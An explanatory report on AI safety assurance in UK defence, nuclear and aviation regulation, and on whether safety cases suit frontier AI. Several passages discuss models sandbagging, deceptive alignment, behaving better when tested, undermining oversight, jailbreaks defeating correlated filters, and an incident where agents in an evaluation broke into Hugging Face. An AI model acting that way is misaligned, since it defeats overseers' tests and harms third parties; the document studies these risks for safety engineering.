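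JSP 936 covers ethics and staff competence, both of which the club left out of its objectives. Each major part of the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. Teams rate the ethical risk of each use of AI, and the highest-rated cases go to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior officials, or in exceptional cases to ministers. Suppliers must demonstrate they are competent to deliver AI the ministry can rely on. If an application is so hard to assure that it creates too much risk, the ministry must not adopt AI for it.

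These rules are less settled than the frequent use of "must" suggests. The ministry's cover note describes JSP 936 as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how they will. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examines the practical challenges of putting Part 1 into operation, which evidently continued after its publication.

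The latest version of Part 1 appears to be 1.1, dated November 2024. The ministry promised a review at least every two years, so one is due about now. Part 2, which contains the guidance, is not available to the general public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page for a discussion tool developed with the defence laboratory Dstl. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether Part 2 recommends the club's objectives or York's methods.

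### Dstl, Adelard and the symposium

Defence staff have contributed to the club's work from early on. Rob Ashmore of Dstl co-wrote the 2018 paper that explained the working group's approach. Dstl also paid for separate work on the same problem, in which Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), at the safety consultancy Adelard, wrote safety case templates for autonomous systems with learned components. They finished the final version in February 2021, the same month York released AMLAS.

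The templates cover safety requirements, hazard analysis, a learned sensor, a monitor for the learned component, and changes to the system over time. They use Claims, Argument, Evidence, an alternative to GSN. An engineer starts with a claim such as "the detector is reliable enough", then makes it more precise, splits it up, or links it to evidence. The engineer must justify each step with a "side claim". If the engineer splits the claim into performance by day and by night, for example, the side claim might be that these two cases cover all the conditions in which the truck will drive.

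Bloomfield and colleagues make particular use of "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim. A rebutting defeater gives reason to believe the claim is false, such as a trial in which the truck failed to stop. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for a claim without showing that it is false, such as the testers never having driven in fog. Engineers add these doubts to the argument and answer them with further claims and evidence. The team held two workshops where staff from the ministry and Dstl looked for defeaters with outside experts from the United States and Germany.

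The technique addresses a gap in the club's 2022 guidance, which had no objective for managing missing or doubtful evidence. A drawback is that engineers have to decide when they have answered a doubt well enough, and Bloomfield and colleagues describe the calculation of overall confidence as "very much a research topic". In many cases the result will be a judgement that no significant doubts remain. The templates are meant as scaffolding, so a contractor has to do more than fill in the blanks.

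More recent contact between the ministry and the club has been about complex systems in general. At the 2026 symposium, James Inge of DE&S, the ministry's procurement arm, gave a talk with colleagues from the defence firms KNDS and Thales on IEC 63187, an international standard for system safety in complex defence programmes. The talk was in the session on complexity. The SCSC programme also lists Inge for a tutorial on developing the standard and a poster about it. The titles do not mention AI. Neither part of Defence Standard 00-056 lists IEC 63187 among its references.

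These links show that the ministry's specialists know the club and have used it to discuss their work, but not that the club changed a defence rule. Ashmore could just as easily have taken ideas from Dstl to the club as from the club to Dstl. Dstl's contract with Adelard is evidence of interest in safety cases, which defence contractors already had to produce.

### Nuclear regulation

In 2020 the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) also had Adelard, now part of NCC Group, review the effect of AI on existing nuclear regulation. ONR supported a "regulatory sandbox" in 2023, for which Adelard wrote trial safety, security and environmental cases. In 2024 ONR published its strategic approach to AI, followed by a joint paper with the American and Canadian nuclear regulators.

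Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), completed for ONR in March, recommends starting with the whole system before analysing the hazards of the AI component. An engineer who starts with a learned component may have little to analyse, because nobody has fully specified how it should behave, its reasoning is opaque, and tests can cover only part of what it might do.

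For a model that checks images of pipework for cracks, an engineer would first ask what happens if the model misses a crack, whether another inspection would find it, and how long the plant could run safely in the meantime. A plant that also inspects the same pipe by ultrasound can tolerate a less reliable model than one that depends on the images alone.

Adelard also recommends using human-factors methods to help operators place the right amount of trust in AI. Operators may have to act as "intelligent supervisors" who notice that a model is going wrong and work out why. This is difficult because they may stop checking a model after seeing it succeed many times, or ignore a real alarm after several false ones.

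For most of the study, Adelard assumes that models stop learning before they enter service. If a model kept learning, its owner would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour was safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases. Adelard is hardly more optimistic than the club's working group, which eight years earlier had listed such systems among the problems that might have no solution.

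In the study, Adelard also raises a concern about off-the-shelf software, which it expects to contain more and more code written by language models. A nuclear site could ban AI from its control systems and still depend on AI-written code in a supplier's product. Assuring the finished plant would then involve both interests at the club's symposium, the safety of AI and the use of AI in engineering.

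The study is advice to ONR, and its recommendations bind nuclear operators only if ONR adopts them. Adelard considers much of the subject unfinished, and the areas it identifies for further research contribute to a separate route map for regulating and deploying AI in the nuclear sector.

### Which documents name the club or York

The clearest official reference to the club is in a military aviation notice. The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment*, issued on 10 October 2025, covers AI that can affect an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features. It lists four pieces of industry guidance "available for consideration": the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's AI roadmap, AMLAS, a joint European and American standard still in development, and the working group's objectives.

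| Document | Status | Reference to SCSC-153, GSN, AMLAS or SACE |
|---|---|---|
| Defence Standard 00-056, Part 1, Issue 8 | Binding through contracts | None in its reference list |
| Defence Standard 00-056, Part 2, Issue 6 | Guidance | None in its reference list |
| JSP 936, Part 1, version 1.1 | Binding on ministry staff | None |
| Military Aviation Authority notice | Guidance | AMLAS and the club's objectives, as guidance to consider |
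| Adelard study for ONR | Advice to the regulator | None among the seven documents in its appendix on standards and reports |

JSP 936 has an indirect link to York. It requires no particular method, but says that data should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. A footnote credits these properties to a 2021 survey by Ashmore, Radu Calinescu and Colin Paterson. York's AMLAS also draws on that survey, but the footnote is not evidence that the ministry took the list from AMLAS.

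Outside defence, the NHS in England's supplementary guidance on AMLAS endorses York's method more strongly than any document in the table does, but it does not endorse the club's objectives.

The aviation notice falls well short of recognising the club's guidance as good practice in HSE's sense. The Military Aviation Authority does not state that meeting the objectives would satisfy its regulations. Instead, a company seeking certification for an aircraft with AI should raise a "Military Certification Review Item", a formal request for the authority to agree its approach. The company could propose the club's objectives, AMLAS, or something else. The authority likewise describes the four sources as relevant for consideration for uncrewed aircraft that do not need certification and for military air traffic control equipment.

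The notice's technical advice is cautious. Early projects should use models that stay fixed after training, and designers should limit how much depends on them, for example by adding a conventional safety monitor. On a drone with a learned landing system, simple software might stop the descent whenever a separate sensor detected something below. The club's guidance also relies on the surrounding architecture to tolerate a component's faults. However, the notice does not attribute its advice to the club, and such monitors are a common safety measure.

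The authority also does not specify which edition of the club's objectives it means, and it credits them to the Safety of Autonomous Systems Working Group, whose successor had started more than a year earlier. The group's web page still offers version 3, so a company would have to agree with the authority whether its aircraft should meet that version or version 4.

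## Whether safety cases suit general-purpose and frontier AI

The pedestrian detector, the drone's landing system and the cancer classifier each do one job in a setting that engineers can describe. A safety case depends on knowing both the job and the setting. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, has no single use. A nurse might use it to summarise notes, a shipping firm to plan voyages and a criminal to write malware. Developers also do not fully specify its abilities in advance, so they test it after training to find out what it can do, including whether it can do anything dangerous.

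Even so, safety cases have caught on among developers of frontier AI, the most capable of these models. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that safety cases could be useful to governments and to companies regulating themselves. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written them into their safety policies. Engineers who had long worked on safety cases in other industries welcomed the interest but had doubts about the results.

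### Upstream and downstream safety

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call the two kinds of work downstream and upstream safety. Downstream safety is the traditional kind and concerns a system in actual use. Upstream safety concerns a general-purpose model before it is put to any particular use, for example whether it could help someone make a bomb or could itself evade human control.

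A humanoid robot in a care home, for example, needs limits on how hard it can press against frail people who may move unpredictably. For one in a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, so the main safeguard may be a way to switch off its autonomy before they approach. The same model could run both robots, and testing the model alone would not show which safeguard was missing.

McDermid and colleagues doubt that analysing a component for every possible use does much to get round this problem, even for simple parts. One of them advised on an electric car motor that could drive a single wheel or a whole axle. Covering all the arrangements was harder than analysing one actual car.

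Downstream engineers trace causes, such as how a stuck valve leads to a wrong dose, while upstream researchers measure a model's capabilities, adjust the model and measure again. For example, Google DeepMind's framework set "critical capability levels" for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. McDermid and colleagues compare these to what aviation engineers call a "particular risk", such as an engine bursting and cutting power, hydraulic and fuel lines at once, and would not call them hazards.

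They think upstream and downstream safety work could inform each other. Upstream tests could produce a list of the ways a model tends to fail, which downstream engineers could use as prompts in a HAZOP. For example, if models are prone to errors under distribution shift, engineers working on a self-driving car would ask whether German road signs differ from French ones in meaning or size, and whether the difference could put the car on an unsafe path. Upstream researchers, in turn, could learn to look for common mode failures, in which several safeguards fail in the same way at the same time. Both suggestions are still research proposals.

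McDermid and colleagues also suggest dividing oversight between regulators. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency would oversee a language model that plans voyages, since it already oversees ships. A national AI regulator would deal with direct uses, such as manipulating an election, and with failures that cross sectors, such as every transport booking system failing at once.

### The AI Security Institute's sketches

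The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests frontier models, took up safety cases in 2024. In *Safety cases at AISI* (2024), it argued that testing the capabilities of existing models was enough because they lacked the abilities needed for the worst outcomes, such as an irreversible loss of human control. More capable models would need other kinds of argument. It added that developers used different methods to make their models safe, and each could tailor a safety case to its own. AISI took its definition of a safety case from Defence Standard 00-56.

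In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* (2025), Buhl, Hilton and colleagues ask for a precise claim about what "safe" means, supported by the usual argument and evidence. The writer of the case sends it to a red team, which looks for flaws and either returns it with criticisms or passes it to the decision-maker.

The arguments often follow a scheme that Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed in 2024. Developers can argue that a model cannot cause a catastrophe ("inability"), that safeguards would stop it from causing one ("control"), that it could cause one but reliably behaves as intended ("trustworthiness"), or that a credible AI adviser vouches for it ("deference"). AISI started with inability. Its *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* (2024) sets out how to argue that a model has no dangerous hacking skills, and describes the template as a proof of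 concept. A full case would also cover the company's safety culture and staff training.

AISI admits that nobody can yet write a full safety case for a frontier model. It therefore works on "sketches", which rest partly on guesses about future experiments. In a February 2025 post, which appears to be AISI's latest general statement on the subject, Buhl and colleagues say they do not know how to word the top claim, which notation to use or how to measure confidence in the argument. They also ask whether future models might "sandbag", or deliberately underperform on a test. AISI researchers have since co-written further sketches, including one on safeguards against misuse and one that relies on AI models debating each other.

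### What York's engineers found missing

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, accept that frontier AI can be safety-critical and that safety cases could help. They object that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but omit much of the method.

Most frontier safety cases start with a finished model. The developer tests it, finds nothing unacceptable and argues that it is safe to release. Feakins and colleagues point out that an airliner is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not because it didn't crash during tests. Tests such as firing birds at an engine confirm only some of those decisions. For a language model, the equivalent decisions include which data to filter out before training and whether to adopt a new design that makes the model's reasoning harder to read.

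An incident in July 2026 supports them. The independent evaluator METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A safety case limited to deployment would not have covered harm done during a test.

Feakins and colleagues also criticise the absence of the risk assessment that normally comes before the argument. In that assessment, engineers identify hazards, remove those they can, reduce the rest and record everything in a hazard log. A named risk owner then accepts the remaining risk or pays for more safeguards. Frontier developers do parts of this in their published model reports, but seldom in one traceable process. Clymer and colleagues limited their cases to catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths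 or billions of dollars in damage, so it is unclear who should deal with a misaligned goal that has so far done only minor harm.

Some of these criticisms are slightly too harsh. Feakins and colleagues concede that *Safety Cases*, AISI's fuller paper by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, does discuss development and risk assessment, though not in much detail. Safety engineers also disagree about whether to review a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object because the Ministry of Defence had considered and rejected risk cases, but McDermid and colleagues had recommended much the same pairing, and Habli is an author of both papers.

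The case study is a GSN diagram whose top claim is that a frontier system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". Under this claim are two hazardous events. The first is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. The second is a model helping someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each event, the diagram sets out controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, with evidence under each.

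In a worked example on weapons, developers cannot remove every dangerous fact from the training data, so they train the model on human feedback to refuse harmful requests. Some requests still get through, so they also train the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. The risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risks, including the risk that training on human feedback can make a model flatter its users.

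The case study shows that the established structure can hold evidence about frontier AI, but not that the evidence is good enough, because the study took it from published research on different models and did not test the argument on a real one.

Their use of ALARP is also less convincing. They note that any chance of human extinction, however small, seems to make the risk infinite, and suggest that ALARP helps by letting a risk owner stop when further safeguards would be grossly disproportionate. But if the harm counts as infinite, no safeguard that reduces its probability is disproportionate. Someone must first decide what probability of catastrophe is tolerable, which ALARP cannot determine.

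### Defining the system and the confidence needed

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) describe eight steps that engineers follow to assure a system like an autopilot. Engineers define the environment, state what the system must do, look for hazards, write safety requirements and check that these deal with the hazards. They then specify how the system will work, build and verify it, and bring everything together in an assurance case.

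Machine learning makes specification and verification difficult because nobody fully understands how a trained model works. For general-purpose models, even the first step is difficult because the environment is unknown. This is worrying because, according to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to verify the system against its requirements. They attribute the accidents to requirements that missed or mishandled a hazard, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where designers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor. Identifying hazards and writing requirements to address them is also the work that a model developer is least able to do without a defined use.

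For similar reasons, the American aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but never software by itself. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that AI developers examine a range of representative uses in detail, including everyday ones. A small harm may become intolerable when millions of people use the same model.

They also separate how safe a system is from how confident anyone can be in that judgement. A critical aircraft function might have to fail less than once in a billion hours. Red-teaming and random testing of AI give "very low confidence" by comparison. Even for the much easier target of less than one failure in a million uses, testers need about three million independent uses without a failure to be 95% confident. The tests must also resemble real use. If a model detects a test and behaves better during it, the results could be very weak evidence of how safe it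 is in real use.

McDermid and colleagues make a similar comparison. Targets for downstream systems may be at most one failure in a million hours, while attempts to "jailbreak" a model, or trick it into breaking its rules, have succeeded tens of percent of the time. They add that the gap may matter less than it appears, depending on what a jailbroken model can do where it is used. A jailbreak rate that would rule a model out of a chemical plant may be tolerable if the model can only draft letters for a clerk to check.

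### From guardrails to layers of protection

Engineers usually put something more reliable around an unreliable component. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a "guard", similar to the conventional monitor that the Military Aviation Authority suggests. They say that making a model safe only by adjusting the model itself is like having a fox guard a henhouse.

AI developers use "guardrails", such as filters on what goes into a model and what comes out. McDermid and colleagues want developers to think in terms of a hierarchy of controls, so that safety never depends on just one. A companion paper by McDermid, Kester Clegg, Jia and Habli proposes how to define such layers of protection for general-purpose AI. The change of vocabulary is useful because it leads people to ask whether the layers fail independently, which is a harder question than whether a guardrail exists.

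Suppose a request for help with a weapon has to get past the model's own training, an input filter and an output filter, and each stops 90% of attempts. If they fail independently, one attempt in a thousand succeeds. If both filters are versions of that model, a wording that gets past one safeguard may get past all three, and the success rate could be close to one in ten. McDermid and colleagues raise the same objection to deference, because an AI adviser trained on the same data as the model it judges may share its blind spots.

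Layers of safeguards also help make sense of a target that allows some incidents. Google DeepMind's framework called for a safety case to keep incidents below a set number, though even one biological attack would be unacceptable. McDermid and colleagues suggest counting an "incident" as an attempt that triggers a safeguard. Developers could then learn from near misses while other layers were still in place to stop an attack.

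### York's BIG argument

In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), Habli, Hawkins and colleagues tried to combine the upstream and downstream arguments in one safety case. BIG stands for balanced (weighing safety against other values such as privacy), integrated (linking social and technical claims) and grounded (keeping to established safety practice). The argument starts with the effects on people and works down to the model.

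| Part of the argument | What developers must show | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | The benefits and remaining risks fall fairly on the people affected, and any trade-offs are justified | York's patterns for ethical arguments |
| System safety | The whole system is safe enough, both inside and outside its intended conditions | SACE |
| Purpose-specific model | The learned component meets the safety requirements passed down to it | AMLAS |
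| General-purpose model | Each dangerous capability is absent or under control | The four arguments from Clymer and colleagues |

A system may depend on either kind of model, or on a purpose-specific model built from a general-purpose one. Habli and colleagues illustrate the links with a system that learned to recommend treatment for sepsis. A sudden change in the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, can seriously harm a patient. The first version recommended a large change in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. The developers gave the model information about changes in dose and retrained it with a penalty for large ones. The figure fell to 8%, which is still more than twice the clinicians' rate, but a reviewer can follow the reasoning from the danger to patients to the penalty used in training.

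The bottom row of the table has no comparable support. A hospital that licenses a language model usually cannot inspect its training data or change how the supplier trained it. For this part, Habli and colleagues redrew Clymer and colleagues' scheme in GSN and required definitions of terms such as "unacceptable outcomes". A year later, Habli was among those criticising frontier safety cases built on that scheme. The BIG argument gives these cases a proper place in a larger structure but doesn't correct their weaknesses. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that such arguments are at an early stage and have not had independent scrutiny.

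### How much of the old practice transfers

Safety engineers have made some of the best arguments against simply copying their methods. McDermid and colleagues say that doing safety analysis largely by hand, as engineers do now, is "intractable" at the scale and pace of general-purpose AI. Users can also adapt a model after its release. York's answer is a "dynamic" safety case that developers keep up to date, with much more automation. Software could flag which claims depend on a replaced model, but someone would still have to judge whether the old evidence applied to the new one.

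A model that behaves differently under test is a deeper problem, and one that mechanical parts such as valves do not pose. Habli and colleagues maintain that safety depends on context, but make an exception for capabilities such as hiding behaviour during tests or undermining oversight, which they consider worrying wherever the model is used. They say developers should make sure, "with high confidence", that models do not behave in these ways, but do not explain how anyone could reach that confidence through tests that the model might recognise.

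Feakins and colleagues report that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected to the safety case format itself in 2025, arguing that it has bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risk. A good one is, but someone whose task is to argue that a system is safe has a reason to stop looking for problems. The review of the 2006 loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft found that a safety case can become a paper exercise. Habli and colleagues admit that industries have adopted safety cases because the approach seems sensible, without firm evidence that it works.

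Habli and colleagues, by contrast, warn against "unnecessary exceptionalism", such as treating catastrophic risks as a separate subject from other harms. Their argument is strong when a language model is part of an ordinary product. For example, hazard analysis can handle the danger of an AI hospital assistant inventing a drug dose, and the hospital can check doses independently. Their argument is much weaker for a model that might conceal what it can do.

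### Independent scrutiny

According to McDermid and colleagues, developers in established industries start the safety case early, scrutiny becomes more independent as the potential harm grows, and a final check supports a regulator's decision before deployment. Outsiders have also tested some frontier models before release.

Habli and colleagues give the example of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an earlier Anthropic model that AISI and its American counterpart evaluated together. The two institutes examined its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and the strength of its safeguards. The American institute found that jailbreaks could get the model to help with potentially harmful requests.

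Tests like these supply evidence for a safety case, but an independent safety assessor also has to judge the argument built on that evidence. The external review of a Google DeepMind safety case about whether a model can scheme, or secretly work against its developers, is closer to this work. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists the lessons from that review in its references and dates them to April 2026.

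### The debate inside the club

The club has hosted this debate for several years. In *AI Safety*, published in the club's May 2024 newsletter, Habli and McDermid (2024) asked which harms safety engineers should address. They preferred to focus on physical, psychological and environmental harm and to treat other problems as possible causes of it. For instance, fake news that undermines trust in a regulator would count if it could lead to people getting hurt. They also considered covering every legal, social and political harm, but thought this might overwhelm existing methods.

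The 2026 symposium talk on general-purpose AI came with a paper (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) in *What's Your Context*. The paper extends the BIG argument to the problems of engineers who have to build a closed-source model into a safety-critical product, such as a conversational assistant for clinicians. Hawkins will give a keynote on the BIG argument in Bristol in February 2027, according to the programme for the Safety Critical Systems Club's *35th Safety Critical Systems Symposium (SSS'27)*.

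These contributions all came from York, but the club has also published other work that contributes to the debate. Bloomfield and Rushby first set out their sceptical approach to assurance cases in the club's 2021 symposium proceedings. Feakins and colleagues defend safety cases against the charge that they end at release, citing a 2008 article from the club's newsletter that criticised "shelf-ware", cases that nobody opens again.

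The club's own objectives, in SCSC-153, are less helpful because they do not appear to have been written for general-purpose models. The 2022 edition came out ten months before ChatGPT, and the title of version 4 still refers to autonomous systems. A hospital building an assistant on a licensed model could use the platform-level objectives to define safe behaviour and the architecture-level ones to plan for wrong answers. It would struggle with the four data objectives, which depend on somebody on the project knowing where the training data came from and being able to check what is in it.
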